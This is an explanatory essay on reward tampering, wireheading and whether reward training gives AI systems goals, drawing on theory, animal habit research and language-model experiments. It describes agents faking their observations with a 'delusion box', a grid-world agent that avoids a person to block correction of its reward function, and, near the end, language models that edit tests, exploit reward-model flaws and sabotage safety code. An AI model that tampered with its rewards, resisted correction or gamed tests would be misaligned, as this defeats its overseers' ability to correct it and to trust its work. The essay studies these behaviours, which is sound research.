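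Welch predicted that intelligent machines would eventually press the button anyway. Like his dog that ignores the pile of treats, they would at first act as past rewards had trained them to, which might include leaving their reward signal alone. But a machine that fully understood its own design would keep thinking about pressing the button. Welch believed that each thought would weaken the earlier training a little by associating the button with good things the machine had felt. Once it tried the button, it would be unable to stop, even if this killed it, because the simple mechanism that learns from rewards cannot take into account that death ends them.

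Welch proposed deterrents, such as pain sensors around the parts the machine shouldn't touch. Tyler thought that a clever machine would get around them, for example by hiring another agent to do the work, and that the only real solution was therefore a machine that didn't want to wirehead.

Welch gives no evidence that thinking about a reward wears away training in this way. The process he describes is also quite different from AIXI's, which tampers because it calculates that tampering pays. An agent that calculates would take its own destruction into account. Suppose the courier robot discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per day. Its options are then worth:

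- Route B every day: 6 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 120
- Tampering, if the owner scraps the robot after one day: 100
- Tampering, if nobody ever interferes: 100 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 2,000

If the robot expects its owner to notice the tampering and scrap the robot, it keeps delivering parcels. But it would gain a great deal by making sure nobody could interfere.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, tested whether a different objective would remove the problem. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of the world. All the agent's observations pass through the box, and the agent can program it to change them in any way. The box stands for any means by which a real agent might control its own inputs. Ring and Orseau considered four agents that plan much as AIXI does but have different objectives.

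The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Ring and Orseau show that the agent will use the box even if it isn't certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without using the box, it will use it once it thinks the probability that there is one is above 1 ÷ (2 − r̄). When r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is about 67%. The agent may use the box at a lower probability, since the calculation assumes that it would otherwise earn the full reward in any world without a box.

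The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for achieving its goal, halved for each step it takes to get there. But its goal depends only on what it observes, so it can achieve the goal by faking the observations. Suppose it needs 10 steps to reach the harbour, while the box could fake a convincing arrival in 3. The real trip is worth 2⁻¹⁰. Using the box is worth at least 2⁻³ times the probability that the box exists, so the agent prefers the box if this probability is above 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

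The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation. The world is hard to predict, so the agent programs the box to show something simple and repetitive.

The knowledge-seeking agent is built to seek observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. If the box only shows what the agent has programmed it to show, the agent learns nothing about the world outside. The agent might try the box, but Ring and Orseau argue that it wouldn't use the box consistently.

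Of the three agents that use the box, the reward-seeker replaces only its reward and can still see everything else, while the other two have to replace what they see. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence because it is the only one that behaves as designed. But an agent that resists delusion isn't necessarily useful. For example, a knowledge-seeking agent working as a courier would have no reason to deliver parcels and might prefer to open them to learn what is inside.

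In a second scenario, the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. In Ring and Orseau's simple case, the only possible replacement is a program that always takes the same action and gets no reward. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own program intact. The box already gives it the maximum reward, so only being rewritten can make it worse off. The courier's calculation was similar, since tampering was worth 2,000 if the robot was left alone. Ring and Orseau call most of their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

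### Goals about observations and goals about the world

Allowing a wider class of objectives doesn't by itself prevent tampering. The goal-seeking agent's goal can depend on its entire sequence of observations, which a Markov reward generally can't do, but the agent still uses the box.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, go further and replace AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the history. A utility function is continuous if events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to it. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent can claim a reward only once, and claiming it at step t gives 1 − 1/t. Claiming it one step later always gives more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

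They are partly motivated by safety. They think AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it received, and that a utility function chosen by the user might be preferable. But that function scores histories, which contain only the agent's actions and observations. If it gives a high score to observations that look like a completed delivery, the agent can get those observations from the delusion box. The designer could give a low score to every history that contains tampering, but would have to know in advance which actions count as tampering.

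Hibbard proposes defining utility on the agent's model of the world, which it infers from its observations. The courier robot's model might include the location of every parcel. Before programming the box, the robot would use its model to predict that its camera would show a completed delivery while the parcels stayed in the van. Its present utility function counts that outcome as a failure.

Hibbard says he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict for the same reason. His model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, both of which he values now. This reasoning is very close to Goertzel's idea of judging the future by present standards.

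Tomasik (2014) points out that agents with goals about the external world can fake success too. The courier might edit its map to show the parcels at the harbour. Tomasik thinks a smart enough agent may avoid this because it can see that the change would make things worse by its current beliefs and values. He calls the argument speculative and says experience with real AI systems may prove it wrong.

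Hibbard's approach also needs an accurate model, but he replies that agents with bad models would have much simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hairdryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

### Learning what to value

Someone still has to write the utility function, and Everitt and Hutter give two reasons why this is hard. The task may involve vague concepts, such as making people happy. The function also has to work with the agent's internal description of the world, which the designers may not understand if it is inside a neural network. Rewards avoid both problems because a person can give more reward when the results are better.

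In 2011, Daniel Dewey argued that a reward agent pursues the reward it observes, whatever its designers meant that reward to stand for. He proposed agents that learn what to value. Such an agent considers many possible utility functions and takes an average, giving more weight to the functions that its evidence makes more probable:

value of an outcome = sum over utility functions u of P(u | evidence) × u(outcome)

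An agent could treat rewards as part of its evidence about what people want, instead of maximising them. But an agent that can control its observations can also control its evidence.

Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess-playing agent that is unsure of its goal. It assigns probability 2/3 to a loss being worth −1 and 1/3 to a loss being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Suppose the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at +1. If it treats this reading as evidence about its goal, it becomes certain that a loss is worth +1. Judged by these new beliefs, losing is better than the neutral position, so the agent prefers to lose. It has changed what it believes it should want to something easier to get. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that learns from rewards in this way, without further restriction, values every action exactly as an ordinary reward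 agent does.

Value reinforcement learning removes the incentive to tamper by restricting which actions the agent may take. Before taking an action, the agent makes two predictions about the reward in each state it might reach. The first is of the reward its sensor will report, and the second is of the reward implied by its current beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take the action only if the two predictions give every possible reward the same probability.

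In the chess example, tampering with the sensor so that it always reports +1 makes that reward certain. The agent currently believes that a loss should earn +1 with a probability of only 1/3, so it is not allowed to lose with the sensor set this way. It is allowed to lose with an unaltered sensor, but that has an expected value of (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so it chooses the neutral position.

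The agent can still learn under this restriction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think you are to find milk, but seeing some should. The agent likewise can't expect an action to move its beliefs in a particular direction, but the reward it then observes can still change them. Under the restriction, an action's value no longer depends on the sensor's reading, and nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering.

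Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea in a simulation with 20 states. The sensor was accurate in some states. In others, it reversed the rewards, always reported −3, or always reported +3. The reward agent always went to a state where the sensor reported +3. Under most settings, the restricted agent was only allowed to enter states with an accurate sensor.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work. It shows that the agent has no incentive to tamper, but the agent could still damage its sensor by accident, or somebody else could damage it. The designer also has to supply initial beliefs about the utility function that match the agent's predictions about honest rewards. In the simulation, two states with sensors known to be honest were enough to work out these beliefs for 10 possible utility functions.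 It is much less clear how to do this for an agent in the real world.

### Changing the reward function

Three years later, Everitt and colleagues separated two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function itself, or it can give the function false information about the world, as the delusion box does. (*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses "wireheading" only for rewriting the reward function's code.)

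Suppose the reward function in use now is R₀, and the ones in use at later steps are R₁, R₂ and so on. An agent can score the future states s₁, s₂, … in two ways:

- By observed reward: R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …
- By the current reward function: R₀(s₁) + R₀(s₂) + R₀(s₃) + …

This is the same contrast Goertzel drew between future and present standards, except that both agents here use ordinary reward functions. Everitt and colleagues trace the use of the current reward function to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

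The paper compares several agents in a small grid world with rocks and diamonds. The agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent visits a person in the grid, the person corrects the function. The agent can also avoid the person or change the reward function directly.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, and collects both |
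| Uses its current reward function and plans for the effects of changes to it | Avoids the person and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores the effects of changes to it | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Tries to learn the intended reward function | Visits the person as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the person shows a disadvantage of judging the future by present standards. It expects that a corrected version of itself would collect diamonds, which are bad according to its current reward function, so it prevents the correction. Goertzel's daughter had good reasons to protect her values, but an agent with the wrong values has the same incentive to protect them. Another design ignores the effects of changes to its reward function. It plans as if it will always follow the current one, so it has no reason to protect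 or interfere with it. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between these designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it.

These results assume, among other things, that the reward function doesn't affect the world directly. If others could read it, an agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. An agent using its current reward function could also still give that function false inputs, so the delusion box needs a separate solution, such as Hibbard's.

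The agent that tries to learn the intended reward function comes closest to Dewey's proposal. It seeks the person's correction because it expects to learn from it. But it never observes the intended rewards, so it can't learn from data alone how people's instructions and behaviour relate to what they want. The designer has to specify that relationship. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even if the designer gets it right, the agent may learn in a harmful way, for example by forcibly interrogating the person about their preferences.

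## Does training on reward give a system goals?

Engineers build objectives into idealised agents. In a trained system, however, reward only changes the policy during training, and the finished policy may never receive a reward again.

Suppose the courier robot has spent months earning a reward for each parcel it delivers to the harbour, and it now drives there every morning. It might do so out of habit, turning left at the bridge because left turns there have led to reward. It might have a goal that coincided with reward during training, such as getting to the harbour with or without parcels. Or it might aim at reward itself, and go to the harbour only because this raises the reading on its sensor. All three policies can earn the same reward in training, so the training record doesn't show which one the robot learned. To find out, someone has to change the situation so that the policies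 would produce different behaviour, as psychologists did with rats in the early 1980s.

### Making the outcome unwanted

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pursuing the food, or it may be responding automatically to the sight of the lever, a response strengthened by the food that followed it in the past. An outcome devaluation test distinguishes between these explanations. The experimenter trains the rat, makes the food unwanted while the rat is away from the lever, and then returns the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. Without any food, the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If it presses less anyway, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with how much it wants the food now.

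*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes two classic experiments. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press for one food while a second food arrived whatever the rats did. They then gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods. The rats pressed significantly less if the aversion was to the food they had worked for than if it was to the free food. A year later, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. The rats with 100 presses cut back when they no longer wanted the food, but the rats with 500 pressed just as much.

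A simple Q-learner would fail this test no matter how little training it had. Its table contains one number for pressing the lever and doesn't record which food that number came from. Spoiling the food elsewhere leaves the number unchanged until the learner presses again and gets a bad result.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) ran a modern version with 27 mice, which pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After similar early training, one group spent two days and the other seven on a schedule in which a press produced a drink only after an unpredictable delay, averaging 30 seconds. Before each test, the mice could drink freely for 45 minutes. They had the flavour they had worked for on one test day and the other flavour on another, to control for simply being full. They then had ten minutes with a lever that did nothing.

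Manusky and colleagues compared the two days with an index:

devaluation index = presses after the earned flavour ÷ total presses on both days

A mouse that pressed 20 times after drinking the earned flavour and 60 times after drinking the other would score 0.25, and a mouse that pressed equally often after either would score 0.5. Mice trained for two days pressed significantly less after drinking their fill of the earned flavour, but mice trained for seven days showed no significant difference.

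In a second test, the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds and any press restarted the wait, so the best policy was to leave the lever alone. The mice with more training pressed more than the others and got significantly fewer drinks, so longer training on reward had made them worse at getting it once the rules changed.

In a further experiment with 39 mice, however, Manusky and colleagues gave some of the animals a drug to suppress activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region linked to habits. Drugged mice with seven days of training again pressed less for the unwanted flavour. Reward had apparently left the mice with both a habit and the ability to press according to whether they wanted the drink, though the habit normally controlled their behaviour.

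### What a failed devaluation test shows

Long training doesn't always produce habits. Klossek and colleagues mention experiments by Colwill and Rescorla in which rats that chose between responses leading to different foods remained sensitive to the value of the food despite extensive training. The reward schedule may matter too. In Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues' *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), reward depended on the number of presses, and the outcome seemed to control the rats' behaviour more as training went on.

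Klossek and colleagues tested the effect of choice on 42 children aged three and four. The children touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to start clips from two cartoon series. Half of them always saw two butterflies and could choose, while the other half saw one at a time. Both groups earned about ten clips from each series. The experimenters then made one series boring by showing its three clips five times over, and let the children touch either butterfly for a minute without playing any clips. The two groups had learned different things from similar rewards, since only the children who had been able to choose preferred the butterfly linked to the fresher cartoon.

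Habits are harder to produce in adults. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues compared 16 people who had trained for one day with 15 who had trained for three, and found that the second group was less sensitive to devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits by extra training. Two used Tricomi's task. In another, students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal they no longer needed than students who had practised twice.

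Devaluation tests are easiest to interpret when behaviour changes at once. The change is good evidence that the animal has a goal in the sense of a representation, because something inside it must stand for the outcome and its present value. When behaviour doesn't change, there are several possible reasons. The devaluation may have been too weak, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Someone who still quite likes a drink and keeps pressing for it is pursuing a goal, but appears to be acting from habit. One way to check is to bring the reward back afterwards. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as other rats when no pellets came, but less once pressing produced pellets again. This showed that they didn't want the pellets, which suggests that their earlier pressing was habitual. De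 Wit and colleagues add that behaviour can also stay the same because goal-directed control is weak, even if the habit is not unusually strong.

### Model-free and model-based learning

Many researchers explain habits and goal-directed actions as two kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free learning, such as Q-learning, strengthens actions that led to reward without learning a model of the environment. Model-based learning learns such a model and uses it to predict the outcome of each action, so a change in an outcome's value can change the choice immediately.

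*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a game, now known as the two-step task, to measure how people combine the two. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. Each round began with a choice between two symbols, here called left and right. Left led to a blue screen 70% of the time and to a green one otherwise, and right did the reverse. The player then made another choice on that screen and might win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so there was always more to learn.

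Unusual rounds help distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose you choose left, land on the green screen against the odds, and win. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because left came before a win. A planner now values green more, so it becomes more likely to choose right, which leads to green more often.

To see this in numbers, suppose that every option starts with a value of 0.5, a win counts as 1, and the step size is 0.2. After the win, the green screen is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A simple model-free learner makes the same correction to left. The values of the first choice are then:

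| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Model-based | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57 |

The players used both methods. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but this effect depended on whether the round had taken the usual course, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the two sets of values to the players' choices. The median player gave 61% of the weight to the model-free values and 39% to the model-based ones. In our example, these weights give a value of about 0.57 for left and 0.53 for right, so such a player would tend to repeat the lucky choice.

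The 39% figure depends partly on the players and the game. People varied, and *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* cites later work showing that the original game offered little incentive to plan. The split also depends on which alternatives the formula includes. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers the rival explanation that people plan but treat a practised sequence of actions as a single unit. A player who repeats "left, then the top option" because the whole sequence won last time looks like a model-free learner.

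Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. Earlier research had linked activity in the ventral striatum to the errors that drive model-free learning. If a separate habit system produced that activity, it should not depend on what the player knows about which symbols lead to which screens. But the activity reflected both model-free values and values computed by planning, and it reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices did too. Model-free learning and planning, though easy to separate in equations, may therefore be parts of a more integrated system in the brain.

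### Can a model-free learner look goal-directed?

Model-free learning corresponds closely to habit when the learner is a simple table, but less closely in more capable systems. Suppose a Q-learner's state includes how full it is of chocolate, and it has practised pressing the lever both hungry and full. It will stop pressing when it is full, even though it has no model of what the lever does. A devaluation test can reveal that such a learner is model-free only if the change in value is new to it.

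In 2018, Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used a model-free method to train a neural network with memory on many rounds of a two-step task. When they stopped changing its connections, it still adapted from round to round, and its choices had the pattern that Daw and colleagues attribute to planning. The network had learned a policy that used the structure of the task, so the term "model-free" describes how a system was trained and doesn't settle how it works afterwards.

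Some neuroscientists think that even model-based learning misses what is distinctive about goals. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) object that model-based learning starts from the present situation and works forward through possible actions. They think people mostly start from a goal and look for actions that would achieve it, which also takes less computation because the number of possible futures grows so fast.

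In O'Reilly and colleagues' theory, a goal links an outcome the person cares about to signs of progress and a plan of action. People weigh the pros and cons carefully when they choose a goal, but once they are committed, progress towards it becomes rewarding in itself. This could explain why someone spends hours playing solitaire when they would never have chosen to in advance. If they are right, goals partly determine what counts as a reward, as well as being shaped by reward. They offer a computer model and testable predictions, but much of the motivation for the theory comes from everyday observations like the solitaire example.

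### The agent that ran past the coin

With machines, researchers can choose the training reward and then test whether the system learned a goal that merely coincided with it during training. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues did this with the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places.

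The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned behaviour that always led to the coin in training, and it kept behaving that way when this no longer worked. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Putting the coin in random places in a small percentage of the training levels made the failure much less common.

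Langosco and colleagues found a similar pattern in a maze where the agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it could never use.

These experiments show that the reward function doesn't determine what a trained agent will do in new situations. They are weaker evidence about whether the agent represents a goal. An agent with the goal of reaching the end of the level would run past the coin, but so would one with a habit of running right and jumping over whatever was in the way. An experimenter could tell these two agents apart by putting the end of the level on the left, clearly marked, and seeing whether the agent turned round.

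### Is reward the target?

The CoinRun agent was not pursuing reward either. If it had been, it would have gone for the coin once it could see that the coin had moved. Alex Turner gave a general argument for expecting this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the policy-gradient methods he was discussing, the training procedure uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations need not have represented reward at all.

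If the courier robot learned by a policy-gradient method, every adjustment so far has strengthened something that led to deliveries. Setting its sensor to 100 would earn far more reward, but the robot has never touched the sensor, so no adjustment has favoured doing this. Unlike AIXI, the robot doesn't contain a formula for choosing whatever leads to the most reward. It might learn about the sensor and still not have the goal of changing it.

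One reply is that training can favour reward-seeking even if nobody builds it in. Suppose the sensor counts a parcel twice if the robot drives past the scanner again. A robot that only wants to deliver parcels earns 6 a day on route B, while one that wants a high count could scan a tenth of its parcels twice and earn 6.6. If the robot ever double-scans during training, the extra reward will strengthen that behaviour. Ajeya Cotra made a similar argument in 2022 about AI systems that learn from human ratings. People make systematic mistakes when rating, so a system that aims for high ratings can score better than one that honestly does what its raters want.

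This reply depends on what comes up in training. It also doesn't show that the system would learn a general goal of getting reward. The robot might have learned only a habit of driving past the scanner twice. A robot that wanted reward would also look for other ways to raise the count, and would stop double scanning if someone repaired the sensor. Broad training with many different loopholes makes the general goal more likely, because the single rule "do whatever raises the score" then covers cases that would otherwise need separate tricks.

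### Learned desires

Turner's argument is about systems that don't necessarily plan. A model-based learner does plan, and it predicts its rewards, so it might seem bound to aim for them. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argues that it generally won't. He describes such a system as a planner with desires, together with a "little demon" that edits them. (By "desires" he means whatever in the system makes it prefer one option to another, including cravings it would rather not have.)

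The planner starts with no desires. It learns how the world works and plans how to get whatever it finds desirable. When something the planner rates at 10 points brings a reward of −5, the demon, which stands for the learning rule, lowers the rating. But the demon doesn't understand the world or the planner's thoughts, so it uses crude rules, such as changing the rating of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. The whole system adjusts towards reward, but the planner wants things like food, friendship or delivered parcels.

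The planner could come to want the reward signal too, since it can also think about that. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, in which the planner wants more reward, all else being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants only reward. He thinks the weak drive is more likely, and that almost all people have something like it.

One of his reasons is the order in which a system learns things. A child discovers that eating candy is rewarding, and only years later learns that candy causes brain signals that predict the reward just as well. By then the reward is no surprise. Similarly, if the courier robot expects 5 units of reward from a delivery and gets 5, the error is 5 − 5 = 0, so nothing changes, even if the robot has just learned that the sensor reading triggers the reward. Its desire for deliveries formed first and stays in place. This protection disappears if the robot ever tries tampering,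 because a reward of 100 would be a very large surprise.

Byrnes also suggests how an animal could pass a devaluation test without further trial and error. In his account, parts of the brain learn to predict features of a plan, such as whether it will lead to a lot of food. Older brain regions then assign those features a value that depends on whether the animal is hungry. When the animal is full, the same prediction of food immediately gives the plan a lower value.

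He presents this as a way of thinking about brains and possible future AI systems, and doesn't test it experimentally. It does show that planning alone doesn't make a system seek reward. He adds that planning "might or might not happen" in model-free systems, and that if it does, its goal may not match the reward.

### Measuring goal-directedness

For language models, which learn from huge amounts of text before any training on reward, researchers often start with the simpler question of how hard a model tries to achieve a goal it is given. Tom Everitt and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). A model can fail a task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. To separate these causes, they gave models tasks in a simulated world of blocks, along with subtasks that tested each ability on its own,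 such as measuring blocks and carrying out a plan. They used the subtask results to predict how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities.

Suppose a model builds a tower 8.5 units high, when random choices would give 4 units and its abilities should allow 10. It has achieved (8.5 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4) = 75% of the possible improvement. Most of the models fell short of their abilities, and prompts that told them to try harder made only a moderate difference. The test can separate inability from lack of effort, but because the prompt supplies the goal, the test can't show whether a model has goals of its own or what goals its training gave it.

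With other measures, you start from a system's behaviour and look for a goal that would explain it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes one such measure. It is roughly how much better you can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a particular goal, with some degree of reliability, than by assuming it acts at random. Suppose the courier faces four streets, one of which leads to the harbour. If it always takes that street, assuming the goal "reach the harbour" reduces your uncertainty by log₂ 4 = 2 bits per choice. If it takes that street 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the reduction is only about 0.64 bits.

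This measure works for any system whose behaviour we can observe, but a habit of taking the harbour street also scores 2 bits. The goals it identifies are objectives, which may not correspond to anything inside the system. Testing the system on unfamiliar streets would help distinguish a goal from a habit, because a habit learned on the old streets should predict less of the system's behaviour on new ones.

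Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals in an environment, and fails rarely enough, its policy must contain a model of that environment. This means that someone could work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment.

The proof does this by giving the agent a choice between goals. Suppose the courier can aim to find the bridge open at most k times in 100 trips, or more than k times. Its first move shows which goal it has chosen. If it chooses well, it will prefer "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at about k = 50, the bridge must be open about half the time. The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often.

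Richens and colleagues also show that agents which only look one step ahead need not contain such a model. This fits the contrast between habit and planning, but the theorem applies however the agent learned, including by model-free methods. It establishes that the agent contains the information, but the agent might not use it in anything like explicit planning. The agent may also have no goals of its own, even if it can pursue any goal it receives.

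### Does a language model want the score or the task?

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to write code that passes automatic tests. Passing the tests usually coincides with doing the task, as reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests to contradict the written instructions. A model can then pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that handles the faulty test as a special case. Several leading models of the time often did this, and GPT-5 passed most of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.

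The result shows that these models sometimes put passing tests ahead of the instructions, but not why. A model might want a high score, have a habit of changing code until the tests pass, or assume that the tests reflect what the user wants. An experimenter could investigate further using a form of devaluation, by convincing the model that nobody will look at the test results and seeing whether it still cheats. A model that stopped at once was probably after the score or something the score leads to, while one that carried on might only have a habit.

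Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic came closer to testing for a general goal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model documents describing 52 invented flaws in the reward models that developers use to score answers, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, without having been trained to. A general tendency to do what reward models score highly would explain this, whereas a set of separate habits wouldn't. But the researchers set out to create this tendency, so their result shows that a language model can learn to pursue a score, not that ordinary training makes it do so.

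Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks with known loopholes. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward in training. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time.

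They then repeated the training with a prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The tasks and the reward for cheating were the same in both cases, so what the model learned from that reward seems to have depended on whether cheating counted as breaking the rules.

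## What does a system that learns only partly by goals look like?

Suppose the courier robot drives to the harbour with its camera on. Its goal is to arrive before noon, so it learns how long the route takes. It also maps every street it passes, including a cul-de-sac that no delivery has ever needed. The goal directs what the robot learns about travel time but not the mapping, which would have been the same if the robot had taken those streets to the market.

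In a partly goal-driven system, goals direct some of the learning, and the rest happens without reference to them. An engineer could tell the two apart by giving the learner the same experience with a different goal and seeing what changes. The experience has to be the same because a new goal usually also changes where the robot drives and what it sees. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 changes to its memory in a day, and 300 of them come out differently when the engineer replays the recordings with the market as the goal. Then the goal directed 30% of the learning. This measure is crude, since one change can matter more than a hundred others.

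A system can have several goals, or pursue one badly, and still be entirely goal-driven. A courier might have to deliver parcels, save charge and avoid scratches, but if every change to its memory depends on at least one of these goals, goals direct all of its learning. The Q-learning robot that got stuck on route A delivered fewer parcels than it could have, but every correction it made was to an estimate of return. Even when such a robot explores at random, it uses the results to correct the same estimates.

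Learning can also be useful for a goal without being directed by it. The engineer probably gave the robot a map because maps help with deliveries, but the robot doesn't take its deliveries into account when it draws the map. Whether such learning is a hidden form of reward-seeking is a separate question. The mixture of habit and planning in animals is also a separate issue, because it concerns how they choose actions.

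### CogPrime's rule for pursuing goals

CogPrime is a design for a machine with roughly human-level general intelligence. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller set it out in the two volumes of *Engineering General Intelligence* (2014). Goertzel's shorter overview, *CogPrime* (2012), describes the system's workings as partly goal-oriented and partly "spontaneous". The overview's first key claim is that a machine can reach general intelligence by using "much of its resources" to seek its goals, which leaves some for other things.

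CogPrime stores most of its knowledge in one large network. The elements of the network, called Atoms, can stand for objects, ideas, procedures or goals. Goal-oriented activity relies on rules of the form

context and procedure → goal

This means that if the context holds and the system carries out the procedure, it has some probability of achieving the goal. The system also records how much evidence it has for that probability.

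Goertzel illustrates the rule with a virtual dog and divides the work into two tasks. The first, which he calls analysis, is to estimate the probability when all three parts of the rule are known. Suppose the dog wants to know whether asking Bob for food will work. If it has asked him ten times and succeeded seven times, it can start from an estimate of 0.7. If it has only asked him for toys, it can reason that the two requests are similar. If Jim has a lot in common with Bob, the dog can also guess how Jim will respond, though with less evidence.

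The second task, synthesis, is to fill in whatever is missing from the rule:

- **A missing procedure:** the owner says "fetch" and there is a ball nearby. The dog searches for behaviour that will please the owner, by varying and combining small programs or by trying out actions in an internal simulation.
- **A missing context:** the dog wants food and knows that begging has worked before, so it looks for a situation where begging is likely to work, probably one with a friendly person in it.
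- **A missing goal:** the dog notices that other dogs are often heading towards food, and adopts following them as a subgoal.

Often two parts are missing at once, and the system has to look for a context and a procedure together.

These goals are representations, since the system stores and reasons about them. Like Hammer's ONA program, CogPrime keeps its knowledge of the world separate from its current goals, so when the dog is full, the system can leave its rule about Bob unused without unlearning it.

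### Learning without a current goal

CogPrime also has activity that goals don't directly drive, which *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) calls "ambient". It includes the spread of attention, the formation of concepts and some of the system's reasoning.

The system spreads attention by giving each Atom a number for its short-term importance and having important Atoms pass some of that importance along their links. As a simplified example, suppose the agent has just built a tower of blocks, and the Atom for "tower" passes on 2 units of importance. If its link to "block" is three times as strong as its link to "snake" (towers and snakes are both long and thin), "block" receives 1.5 units and "snake" 0.5. Atoms above a certain threshold make up the system's working memory. The system also learns from this process by forming links between things that tend to occur together.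 The calculation doesn't involve a goal, though its results may be useful later. For example, Goertzel suggests that the link between towers and snakes might one day inspire a tower with a snake's head.

Concept formation builds new ideas out of old ones, by grouping things with common features or by blending two ideas. For example, the virtual dog may not know at first which other dogs will be mean to it. After meeting several mean ones, it may notice what they have in common and form a concept like "pit bull" without anyone teaching it. It can then use the new concept as a context in its rules.

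However, Goertzel gives the pit bull example in his discussion of synthesis, where concept formation helps the dog achieve its goals. Concept formation can evidently run with or without a goal. The spread of attention also depends partly on goals, because patterns that helped achieve a goal in the past receive more attention. A diagram of CogPrime's components therefore can't show how much of its learning is goal-driven. To find out, someone would have to run the system and see which changes depended on its goals.

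Goertzel includes unguided learning for two reasons. The first is that it prepares the system for goals it doesn't have yet. An agent that has played with blocks for no purpose will be better at building a surprising structure when someone asks for one. The request may also lead it to discover patterns that it uses in later play.

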